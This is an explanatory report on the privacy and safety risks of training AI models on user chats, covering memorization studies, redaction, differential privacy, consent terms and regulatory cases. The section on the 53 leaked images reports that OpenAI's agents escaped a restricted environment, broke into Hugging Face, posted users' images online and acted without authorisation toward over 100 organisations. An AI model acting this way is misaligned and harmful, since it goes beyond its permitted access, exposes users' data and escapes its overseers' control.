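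Small differences between training runs can change the outcome, so a safe result from one run does not show that the training method is safe. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which changed details such as the order of the data. Compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points between seeds, and by as much as 26. Developers therefore need to test every version they intend to release. The tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test with only harmful requests.

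Backdoors are harder to find, since a model with one behaves normally unless a test contains the trigger. Planted facts are also hard to find, because nobody can write a question about every possible false claim. Comparing the new model's answers with the previous version's on a large sample of real requests could reveal unexpected changes, but only on subjects that the sample covers.

A developer could also use a classifier to block harmful requests before the model answers, whatever users' votes have taught the model to say. The classifiers that Cao and colleagues trained on the original models still recognised harmful requests after every round of fine-tuning on harmless data, even when the model had begun complying with most such requests. They were less accurate on requests from unfamiliar sources, however, so they would need regular testing too.

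## Personal information in training data

Training on users' conversations can expose private information even if it doesn't change the model's behaviour. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't put on a website. Someone may describe a symptom before mentioning it to their family, paste in a contract that their employer considers confidential, or ask how to comfort a friend who has had a miscarriage. The record then includes the friend's miscarriage, even though the friend never used the product or knew about the conversation.

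Web pages contain private facts about other people too, but somebody chose to publish each page, and the people it mentions have some chance of finding it and objecting. People outside a company can't search its logs for their own names. The context that makes interaction data useful can also include sensitive information. For example, a coding agent's log may include the password to a customer database because the agent needed it to run a program.

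### Where the information can escape

A fault or a break-in can expose stored conversations before any training begins. In March 2023, for example, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Training creates more copies on systems that more employees and programs can access, and deleting a chat from an account may not remove a copy already in a training set.

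Human reviewers may read the conversation as well. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers, for example, had to read customers' prompts. In 2019 *The Guardian* reported that contractors who checked recordings from Apple's voice assistant, Siri, regularly heard medical discussions and couples having sex. Apple suspended the checks and later resumed them only for customers who opted in. Google has warned users of its Gemini chatbot not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

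A company can reduce how much personal information its reviewers see by removing identifying details first, showing each reviewer only a short extract, or having language models do the reading, as OpenAI did when it replayed ChatGPT conversations with unreleased models. But it can't easily eliminate human review, because someone has to check the models' work.

During training, programs read the stored conversations, and any program that also has internet access can send them elsewhere. After training, the model may reproduce parts of the data when someone prompts it.

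### The 53 leaked images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company found 53 instances in which an image a user had put into ChatGPT ended up on an image-hosting site, under an unlisted link. It was the first publicly known case of OpenAI's agents mishandling user data.

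OpenAI declined to say when the agents had posted the images or whether the images showed real people, according to Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026) in *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*. *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the 53 cases could mean 53 images or 53 users, some with several images each. OpenAI said that the hosting sites had taken down most of the material and that it was working to remove the rest.

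The agents had access to the images because OpenAI trains on some customers' data, and these customers had not opted out. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removes account details from the data, then uses a version of a tool called Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers.

OpenAI said it could not link the leaked images back to users' accounts. This makes the images harder to trace through OpenAI's records, but presumably also prevents the company from warning the people affected. An image can still identify someone if it shows their face or a letter addressed to them. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Seetharaman and colleagues that the preparation might not remove all identifying information, and that what remained could leak while a model worked.

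The leak came from OpenAI's training and testing systems. The images were stored files, not memorized images that a model had reconstructed from its parameters. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the agents apparently got them from the company's training data. An agent with the same access could have leaked them even if no model had learned anything from them. OpenAI has not explained why the agents posted the images. Users' requests can serve as practice tasks in reinforcement learning, so an agent may have received an image as part of a task and uploaded it to use an online tool, but this is a guess.

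How to prevent a leak depends on its source. Cutting the agents off from the internet would have prevented this leak, but it would not have addressed memorization. A training method that prevents memorization would not have stopped this leak, because the agents could still have reached the files.

OpenAI found the images during a review it began after its agents escaped a restricted environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. It said the images had leaked before it added safeguards in response to the break-in. By early October, OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026).

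By 16 October, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents of all kinds. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that by then the company had blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. It had also extended its monitoring to all traffic from reinforcement learning and evaluation. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published anything further about the images, including whether any are still online.

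### How a model memorizes a phone number

If a training example contains the sentence "You can reach Maria on 555-0142", training on it makes the model slightly more likely to produce those digits after "You can reach Maria on". One example usually has little effect among thousands of others, but the effect grows with each repetition. Someone who later gives the model the start of the sentence may get the number back. Researchers call this extraction.

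*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) measured how many repetitions it takes for a model to reproduce personal information. The researchers planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models with one or two billion parameters on this data, then prompted each model with the text that preceded each address or number. They counted an extraction as successful if the correct address or number appeared anywhere in the reply.

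Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 3 1B revealed almost none after ten appearances and 61.7% after 50. To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 details at different frequencies. It revealed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

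However, no number of repetitions is safe in general. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) reports that the same model, Llama 3.2 1B, revealed 33.5% of phone numbers that had appeared only once in its fine-tuning data. Qwen 2.5 1.5B revealed 44.8% of them, and over 94% of numbers that had appeared five times. The two studies used different data and training settings, which evidently matter as much as the number of repetitions.

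Both attacks require the attacker to know the text that comes before the secret. A stranger seldom knows this, but a former colleague might know how someone signs their emails. Noor and colleagues also trained their models on a task that involved copying personal details, which probably made the models more likely to reveal them. A chatbot fine-tuned on ordinary conversations would probably reveal less under the same attack.

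Most personal details in a chat log are in the user's messages. Fine-tuning typically teaches the model to write the replies rather than the messages, but this doesn't fully protect the user. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write follow-up plans from German hospital records. Names appeared in the records but not in the plans the models learned to write. The researchers then gave each model the text before a name plus the name's first letter. Llama 3.2 1B completed the name correctly 91 times, up from 25 before fine-tuning.

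The correct answers covered only 15 different names both before and after fine-tuning, which makes the increase less alarming. A model that had never seen the records still succeeded 25 times, so some names are easy to guess. Larger models reproduced more names overall, but fine-tuning didn't consistently raise the number for models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

In these records, the number of times a name appeared explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the models output it. The models seldom memorized names in document headers, even though these were among the most frequent. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more. This is compatible with the experiment on planted details, because that experiment held most other things constant. Repeating a given phone number makes it easier to extract, but in real data, a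 name that appears 50 times may still be less likely to be extracted than one that appears twice in a context that favors memorization.

Removing repeated records therefore helps but is not enough, especially since near copies can also cause memorization (*Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, 2026). Developers also need to try extracting personal information from the model themselves. Many privacy audits instead use membership inference, which tests whether an example was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model gives it an unusually high probability. Noor and colleagues found that membership inference scores were bad at predicting which details would be extracted. The three scores' accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

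### Privacy Filter

A model can't memorize a phone number that never enters its training data. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026 for anyone to download, removes such details from text. OpenAI itself uses a fine-tuned version.

OpenAI built the tool by taking a pretrained language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that labels every token in the text at once. The model can use the words on both sides of a name, which helps it distinguish a private person from a public figure whose name should stay. Labels show which category a token belongs to, if any, and where it falls within the name or other item. In "ask Maya Chen today", "Maya" begins a private person's name, "Chen" ends it, and the other words are outside any category. A final step chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, so a name can't end without having begun. A placeholder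 then replaces each stretch of text assigned to a category.

The eight categories are private people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses and dates, along with account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI tested the filter on a public benchmark after correcting errors in the benchmark's labels. The filter found 98.08% of the personal details, and 96.79% of what it flagged was correct. At those rates, for every million personal details, it would miss about 19,200 and wrongly mask about 32,500 other pieces of text.

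Results on real conversations could be worse. In one test on specialised text, the filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 54%. OpenAI raised it to 96% by fine-tuning the filter on a small amount of similar data. OpenAI also warns that performance may vary across languages and naming conventions, and that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

Such errors are systematic. A filter that misses an unusual surname will probably miss it again in the next message, so the names left in the data may be ones that appear many times, which a model is more likely to memorize. The released version also works only on text, so a company that wants to hide faces in photographs needs a different tool.

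### Why a story without names can identify someone

Suppose a user writes that they are a midwife, have twins and are suing the local hospital. The message contains nothing that Privacy Filter would remove, but the user's colleagues would know at once who wrote it. A few ordinary facts can narrow the search quickly. If each of three unrelated facts is true of one person in 100, only one person in a million fits all three, and a town of 50,000 would contain, on average, 0.05 other people who match. Real facts are often related, so they narrow the search less, but a long conversation contains far more than three.

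In 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each person's name. Reporters at *The New York Times* were able to identify a woman in Georgia from her searches because AOL had grouped each person's searches under one number. Separating a chatbot user's conversations from one another makes identification harder, but a single conversation can reveal as much as months of searches.

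Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, made a similar criticism of Privacy Filter in Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). She said that a small amount of text can identify a person even after explicit identifiers are removed, and that language models are very good at inferring sensitive facts from harmless-looking remarks. For example, a model might infer that someone is pregnant from a few questions about food and tiredness, even if they never mention pregnancy.

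OpenAI agrees that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool" and calls it one component of a larger system. The critics' objection therefore applies less to the filter than to describing the filtered conversations as anonymized, as OpenAI did after the image leak. Removing more detail would make that description more accurate but the data less useful, because a model can learn little from a conversation about a custody dispute once the facts of the dispute are gone.

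### Differential privacy

Differential privacy leaves the details in the data and limits how much any one person's data can change the result of training. Let $D$ be a dataset and $D'$ the same dataset without anything from one user, Maria. Training involves random choices, so a training procedure $M$ can produce many different models from the same data. The procedure satisfies user-level differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

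$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. $S$ could be all the models that reveal Maria's phone number. If $\varepsilon$ is close to zero, training is about as likely to produce such a model without Maria's conversations as with them. The small number $\delta$ leaves room for rare exceptions.

Larger values of $\varepsilon$ give much weaker guarantees. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, including Maria's data can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 1.1. When $\varepsilon$ is 5, the factor is about 148, so including her data could raise a one in 10,000 chance to about 1.5%. These factors are upper limits, and the actual effect may be far smaller.

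The usual method changes how each training step works. The developer picks a random group of users and calculates $g_u$, the change to the model's parameters that each user's data would cause. Any change larger than a limit $C$ is shrunk to that size, which is called clipping. The developer then adds up the changes, adds random noise and divides by $n$, the planned number of users per step:

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_u g_u\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_u\rVert}\right)+\text{noise}\right)$$

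The noise follows a bell curve whose standard deviation is $\sigma C$, so the developer can strengthen the protection by choosing a larger $\sigma$.

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, and four users' data would change it by 0.4, −0.2, 0.6 and 8.0. The 8.0 comes from Maria, who has pasted the same phone number into dozens of messages. With $C=1$, clipping reduces her change to 1.0 and leaves the others unchanged. The total is then 1.8 with Maria's data and 0.8 without it. If $\sigma=2$, the noise typically shifts the total by about 2 in either direction, so nobody can be confident from the result that Maria's data was included.

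With only four users, this noise also ruins the training step, because after division by four the average change is 0.45 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 similar users, the average change would still be 0.45, but the noise's standard deviation would be only 0.0002. A company with millions of users can therefore provide much stronger privacy than a hospital with a few thousand records, for the same loss of accuracy. Training repeats the step many times, and each repetition reveals a little more information, so the final $\varepsilon$ covers all the repetitions together.

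Many experiments protect single examples instead of users, which is easier but weaker. If Maria's phone number appears in 50 examples and $\varepsilon$ is 5 for each, the limit for all 50 together can be as high as 250, which is too high to be a meaningful guarantee. Even user-level protection doesn't cover a fact that many users mention. If 30 pupils discuss the same rumour about a teacher, the method limits what the model learns from each pupil, but the model can still learn the rumour. The method also doesn't stop reviewers or agents from reading the original files.

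### What the protection costs

Noor and colleagues repeated their experiment with differential privacy for single examples, at $\varepsilon=5$. They extracted none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts, even those that appeared 50 times and so had no useful formal guarantee. Sampling ten replies for each detail didn't help. Results at $\varepsilon=3$ and $\varepsilon=8$ were similar.

The table shows how accuracy changed from ordinary to private fine-tuning on two tasks. On the second, random guessing would score about 33%.

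| Model | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% → 77.8% | 78.8% → 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% → 83.3% | 86.5% → 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% → 74.7% | 74.6% → 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% → 47.8% | 54.1% → 32.4% |

These losses are too large for most products, but private training can probably be done with smaller ones. For a fair comparison, the researchers used the same settings for both kinds of training, including small batches of 64 examples. Private training generally works better with larger batches, which dilute the noise, and Szep and colleagues found that it also often needed higher learning rates and longer training.

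Clipping without noise barely reduced accuracy, but its protection was unreliable. With clipping, Llama's extraction rate stayed near zero for details that appeared up to ten times but reached 100% for those that appeared 50 times. Gemma 3's extraction rate at 50 repetitions was higher with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%).

Protecting the data used in one stage of training doesn't protect data added in the next. Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, which limits what the model can reveal about its pretraining data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model revealed 45.8% of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data.

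Szep and colleagues used the hospital records to compare differential privacy with methods that teach an already fine-tuned model to withhold or forget names. Differential privacy reduced one measure of leakage by over 60%, more than any other method, but its results varied a lot between runs. The other methods were quicker and more consistent, and they did better when the researchers sampled many random replies from the model. However, they need examples of the personal details the model should withhold, and they offer no mathematical guarantee for any details the developer overlooks.

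### Private keyboards and synthetic data

Phone keyboards have used differential privacy on a large scale for years. Gboard, Google's keyboard, suggests the next word as a person types, and Google trains the models behind it partly through federated learning. Each phone downloads the current model, calculates an update from what its owner has typed and sends back only the update. Because an update can reveal some of the text, Google limits the size of each update and adds noise. In 2023 it reported that all of Gboard's next-word neural networks had formal guarantees of differential privacy.

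Chatbots are harder to train this way. Gboard's models are small enough to train on a phone, so the text can stay there. A chatbot's conversations usually reach the company's servers when the user sends them, so federated learning would do little to keep them from the company. The clipping and noise could still limit what the trained model reveals, but most of the risks of storing and accessing the conversations would remain.

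Developers can also learn from users through private synthetic data, by fine-tuning a language model on real conversations with differential privacy, having it write artificial ones, and training other models on those. The privacy guarantee extends to the artificial conversations and any model trained on them, as long as the real conversations aren't used again. Reviewers can read the artificial conversations instead of the real ones. Without differential privacy, the first model could include memorized personal details in the artificial conversations.

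In 2025, Apple described a method that doesn't require collecting users' real text. To improve features such as email summaries, Apple has a language model write many artificial emails and sends numerical representations of them to the phones of people who share usage data. Each phone compares them with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports the closest match, with enough random noise that Apple can't trust any single report. Across many phones the noise largely cancels out, and Apple learns which artificial emails are most like real ones.

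Both methods work best for common kinds of text. Noise that hides one person's contribution also hides requests that only a few people make, which are among the hardest for a developer to invent.

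## Consent, default settings and the law

Removing names and adding noise can limit what a trained model reveals about someone, but neither gives the company permission to train on that person's conversations. For consent to mean much, people have to know what will happen to their data, have a real choice, agree to a specific purpose and be able to change their minds later. Most large chatbot companies train on conversations by default and let users opt out.

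### What six companies told their users

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examines how Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI explain their use of chats. The researchers collected 28 documents, including each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, the narrower policies it linked to and the help pages a new user would find in the chatbot. They labelled the contents by hand, mostly using categories from California's consumer privacy law, and a second researcher checked each set of labels. This method shows what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do.

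The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies didn't cover the subject. King and colleagues relied on a notice to users in Amazon's Nova chatbot that the company might review and keep their conversations to improve its services, "including AI models". Anthropic joined the other five only when it announced a change of terms, after the researchers had collected the policies.

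Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chose a different period, but it kept chats for three years if human reviewers had seen them.

King and colleagues also report that four companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google said it did so only if teenagers opted in. The researchers inferred that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did so because they let teenagers open accounts and their policies didn't exclude teenagers' chats from training. The inference is shaky for Amazon, since the paper's summary table lists it as not allowing such accounts. Microsoft said it did not train on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Anthropic accepted only adults but did not check their ages.

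### The terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that people with individual accounts would have to choose a training setting by 8 October to keep using Claude. OpenAI's rules are spread over several pages, including a help page on training and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). The table compares the two companies' terms for individual users.

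| | OpenAI (March and June 2026) | Anthropic (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Training is on unless the user opts out | Users choose at sign-up or in a pop-up, where the switch was already on |
| Retention | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off |
| Business accounts | No training unless the organisation opts in | The consumer terms don't apply |
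| Feedback after an opt-out | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation | Anthropic keeps the feedback for five years and may train on it |

Anthropic asked every existing user about training in a pop-up, but ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025) describes a prominent "Accept" button above a smaller training switch that was already on. Anyone who pressed "Accept" without turning the switch off therefore agreed to training and to five years of storage. European privacy law does not treat a pre-ticked box as consent.

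Anthropic's new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so an old chat was exempt unless the user continued it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, warned in 2024 that quietly changing terms to permit new uses of data already collected could be unfair or deceptive. Anthropic did not change its terms quietly, but a user might easily miss that resuming an old chat would bring all of it under the new terms.

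### How the terms measure up

Few users are likely to know the rules in full. King and colleagues had to read at least six documents to work out what OpenAI did with chats, and they found that nearly every company's main privacy policy left out some of its practices. The exception for feedback is particularly easy to miss. A user could read all of OpenAI's explanation of 13 March 2026 without learning that a thumbs-down can make a conversation available for training even after the user has opted out.

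Users of both products can switch training off without losing the chatbot, but most people never change a default, especially one with no visible effect on the product. OpenAI labels its switch "Improve the model for everyone", and King and colleagues criticise this wording as an attempt to make people feel guilty about opting out. The label fairly describes the aim, but it doesn't indicate that a contractor might read the conversation.

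The terms are least specific about what the data will be used for. "Improving our services" covers fixing a bug, teaching a model a friendlier tone and giving an agent practice tasks. Users who hoped their complaint would help fix a bug probably didn't imagine it being used to give an agent practice tasks. Such tasks may be how some of the 53 leaked images reached the internet. A company could offer separate choices for safety testing, human review and training, since someone might accept one and refuse another.

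### People who never agreed

A user who tells a chatbot about a friend's miscarriage can't consent on the friend's behalf. Privacy laws often give the friend rights over information a company holds about her, but to use them she would first have to suspect that the information exists. Even then, the company may not give her access to it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI gives people access to personal information in its training data only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to them. Someone with a common name may learn only whether the name appears.

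The practical way to protect the privacy of people mentioned in a chat is to remove identifying details and leave especially revealing conversations out of training, even if the user's settings allow training. Asking everyone mentioned for permission would be impossible, and banning users from discussing their friends would make chatbots useless for much of what they are good at.

Children may be unable to consent legally and are less able to judge what they are giving away. OpenAI requires parental permission for users under 18. A company that excludes minors from training also has to identify them, and a child can pass as an adult by giving a false date of birth. Stricter age checks would mean collecting more personal information, such as identity documents, from everyone. King and colleagues recommend that developers never enrol children in training by default, which would at least protect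 those who give their real age.

At work, the employer usually decides whether employees' conversations are used for training. An organisation can opt its OpenAI business account in to training without asking each employee, and its administrators can read what employees type. An employee who objects has to persuade their employer or avoid the tool. Privacy regulators in Europe are generally sceptical of consent from employees because refusing a manager can have consequences. Employers also have a problem when an employee uses a personal account with training turned on, because the employee may be sharing a client's files without the right to do so.

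### Why deleting a chat leaves its influence

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI generally removes it from its systems within 30 days. Exceptions include conversations that OpenAI has already separated from the account and stripped of identifying details for training. This separation protects the user's privacy, but OpenAI may then be unable to find the conversation if the user wants to withdraw it. OpenAI's training opt-out covers only new conversations. Anthropic promises to keep deleted chats out of future training.

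None of this changes a model that has already trained on the conversation. Suppose a model has a single parameter $w$, and each training example $x$ moves it halfway towards $x$:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\frac{1}{2}(x-w)$$

The parameter starts at 0. Maria's conversation has $x=8$ and moves it to 4. The second user's conversation has $x=4$, so the parameter stays at 4. If Maria now asks the company to remove her data, the company could subtract the 4 her conversation added, which would return the parameter to 0. But without her conversation, the second user's would have moved it from 0 to 2. Maria's data changed what the model learned from the second user, and in a real model it would affect every later step.

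The only sure way to remove a user's data from a trained model is to retrain the model without it. Chats mostly enter during fine-tuning, so the company can restart from a copy saved before that stage instead of repeating the whole process. Even this is far too expensive to do for each request.

Developers can make retraining cheaper by planning for it. If they split the data into 20 parts and train a separate model on each, a deletion request requires them to retrain only one model. The 20 models then produce answers jointly, usually with some loss of quality. This works well for occasional requests, but if 100 requests fall on the parts at random, the expected number of parts they leave untouched is only

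$$20\times\left(1-\frac{1}{20}\right)^{100}\approx 0.1$$

King and colleagues mention a related design from the Allen Institute for AI that lets data owners decide when their data is active in a model. This would suit a publisher or a hospital better than millions of individuals.

Approximate unlearning takes much less computation. The developer fine-tunes the finished model so that it stops producing certain information. But researchers have often recovered information that had supposedly been removed, for instance by fine-tuning the model again. Success is also hard to confirm, because a model that no longer outputs a phone number may still contain it.

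OpenAI told Canadian regulators that removing specific personal information from a trained model is not currently feasible. Instead, it uses a blocklist to keep verified details out of ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of later training runs. The original data's influence then ends when the company retires the old model, unless it used that model's outputs to train the new one. The wait can be long, but OpenAI did retire GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. Differential privacy avoids much of the problem by limiting each person's influence on the model from the start.

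### Training without consent under European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. One basis is consent. Another is legitimate interest, which a company can rely on if it has a lawful aim, needs the data to achieve it, and the aim outweighs the effect on the people concerned. OpenAI's European policy gives legitimate interest as its basis for training, so the company doesn't have to ask users first, though they can object.

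In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted that legitimate interest can justify training an AI model, but companies have to show that it does in their case. The Board said regulators should consider whether people could reasonably expect the training and what safeguards the company offers, such as an easy way to opt out.

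The opinion also covers what happens to a model after unlawful training. The EDPB (2024) holds that a model trained on personal data can't always count as anonymous, so regulators have to judge each case. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that they should consider how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. Extraction tests therefore matter legally, and the experiments with phone numbers suggest that their results will vary greatly between models.

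According to a presentation by the EDPB (2025), if a model really is anonymous, unlawful training should not affect its later operation. A company could therefore train on chats without a legal basis, show that nobody can extract personal data from the model, and perhaps keep it, though a regulator could still punish the original training. This is a reasonable outcome for users who mainly fear exposure, but it offers little to those who objected to contributing at all.

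In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding Article 88c to the GDPR, to state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. Agence Europe (2026) reported that the EU's data protection bodies supported the idea if it came with safeguards, but that the member states opposed it in a compromise text of 15 April. Its headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*, is an overstatement, because rejecting the article would leave the existing legitimate interest test in place, and a company could still argue that its AI training meets that test.

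Supporters such as Truth on the Market, in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), wanted the article because it would have given AI developers a clear basis for their work. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* considers the article a modest clarification and points out that the right to object becomes largely theoretical after training. An objection can stop a company from sending further marketing emails, but it can't undo a training run, which is the strongest reason for asking people beforehand.

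### Italy's fine and the question of who decides

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, was the first to test these rules when it temporarily banned ChatGPT from processing Italians' data in March 2023, ten days after the bug that exposed the titles of users' conversations. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found the company had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data "without having an adequate legal basis". The Garante also objected to the lack of age checks and to OpenAI's failure to report the bug, and ordered a six-month public information campaign.

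The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 without considering whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU answers mostly to the regulator of that country. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and that Ireland's regulator recognised it as the company's European base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish earlier violations, but the court held that the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, as other national regulators had done with theirs.

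In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm notes that the accusations remain open and expects the Irish regulator to deal with them. More than three years after the ban, the case had produced no binding answer on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training on Italians' chats. A company can train and retire several generations of models in that time, so even a ruling against it may come too late to affect the model that led to the complaint.

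### What Canadian regulators required

In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published a joint investigation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate need to train on users' chats and that the benefits were proportionate to the remaining privacy risk, partly because the company filtered out personal information first.

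They nevertheless found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent. The company had relied on implied consent, inferred from people's use of the product. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan regulators said it needed express consent, because the chats could still include sensitive information and few people at the time would have expected a company to train on their conversations or let contractors read them. Quebec's regulator found that the privacy setting should have been off by default and that people using the free website without an account had received too little information.

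OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but agreed to several changes. It had three months to start telling people without an account, before they type their first message, that it may review their chats and use them for training. It did not agree to switch training off by default.

The regulators disagreed about whether this was enough. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada declared the complaint conditionally resolved, while Quebec's regulator considered the consent issue unresolved. One of the federal regulator's reasons was that the public now knows more about AI training, so more people can expect it. People's expectations have changed since 2022, but under this reasoning a company can make a practice more acceptable by continuing it until it is widely known.

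### Iruda and the limits of a broad purpose

South Korea's case over the chatbot Iruda shows the risk of using intimate messages for a purpose their writers did not expect. People uploaded their private KakaoTalk messages to Science of Love, an app run by the start-up Scatter Lab, to get an analysis of their relationships. The company then used messages from its apps to build Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, released in December 2020. Users soon noticed what looked like real people's names and addresses in its replies.

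In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The company had told customers that it might use their data to develop new services. The commission decided that people who logged in to an app for relationship advice could not have understood this to include a chatbot that would talk to strangers. It also found that the company had collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent.

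The other person in each conversation had written half of the messages but may never have heard of Science of Love. A clearer notice would have informed only the customer.

Phrases such as "improve our services" are about as vague as "develop new services". But chatbot companies today have a better case than Scatter Lab did, because they use chats to improve the kind of product people were already using, and they usually tell users that this includes training AI models. Their case would be weaker if they used therapy-like conversations to build an advertising system, for example.

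### Orders to delete recordings and models

In the United States, the FTC's cases have mostly concerned broken promises and children. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, for longer than necessary and of failing to delete them when parents asked. Amazon had kept written transcripts after parents deleted the audio. Without accepting the accusations, it agreed to pay $25 million and to stop improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. The FTC rejected the idea that a company may keep children's data indefinitely because it might be useful for training algorithms.

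The FTC has sometimes gone further and ordered companies to destroy the models. Everalbum ran a photo storage app and used its users' photos to develop face recognition. A 2021 settlement required it to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, along with the algorithms it had developed from users' photos. King and colleagues count three such cases: Everalbum, the company formerly called Weight Watchers, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. As of 2025, they knew of no FTC action against a major chatbot developer over privacy.

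A deletion order removes the profit from unlawful training, which a modest fine may not do. It also solves the problem of withdrawn consent, since the data's influence disappears with the model. But destroying a major chatbot, unlike destroying a face recognition program, would disrupt the work of millions of people who had done nothing wrong. A regulator could instead require the company to return to the version from before it added the disputed chats and fine-tune that version again. This would be expensive enough to discourage violations, but it would be possible only if the company had kept that version and a record of which chats it used.

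### What happened to Character.AI's chats

A company may still hold a user's records after the terms the user accepted no longer apply. Character.AI, a service for talking to chatbots with invented personalities, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company planned to sell its platform along with private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, including about 2.1 million belonging to minors. Some of these users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with "therapist" characters. The records also included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

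Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued the policy still permitted the transfer of user data in the sale. Such terms are common; OpenAI's European policy, for example, also allows it to transfer personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy. For a company, transferring a business with its records differs from selling the records alone, but users may see little difference if a stranger ends up with their conversations.

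The attorneys general of 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked early on for nine conditions on the use of Character.AI's user data. The draft sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). In mid-November the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which had existed for one day and offered $10 million. Constantin reports that, according to the states, the deal would not have required the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

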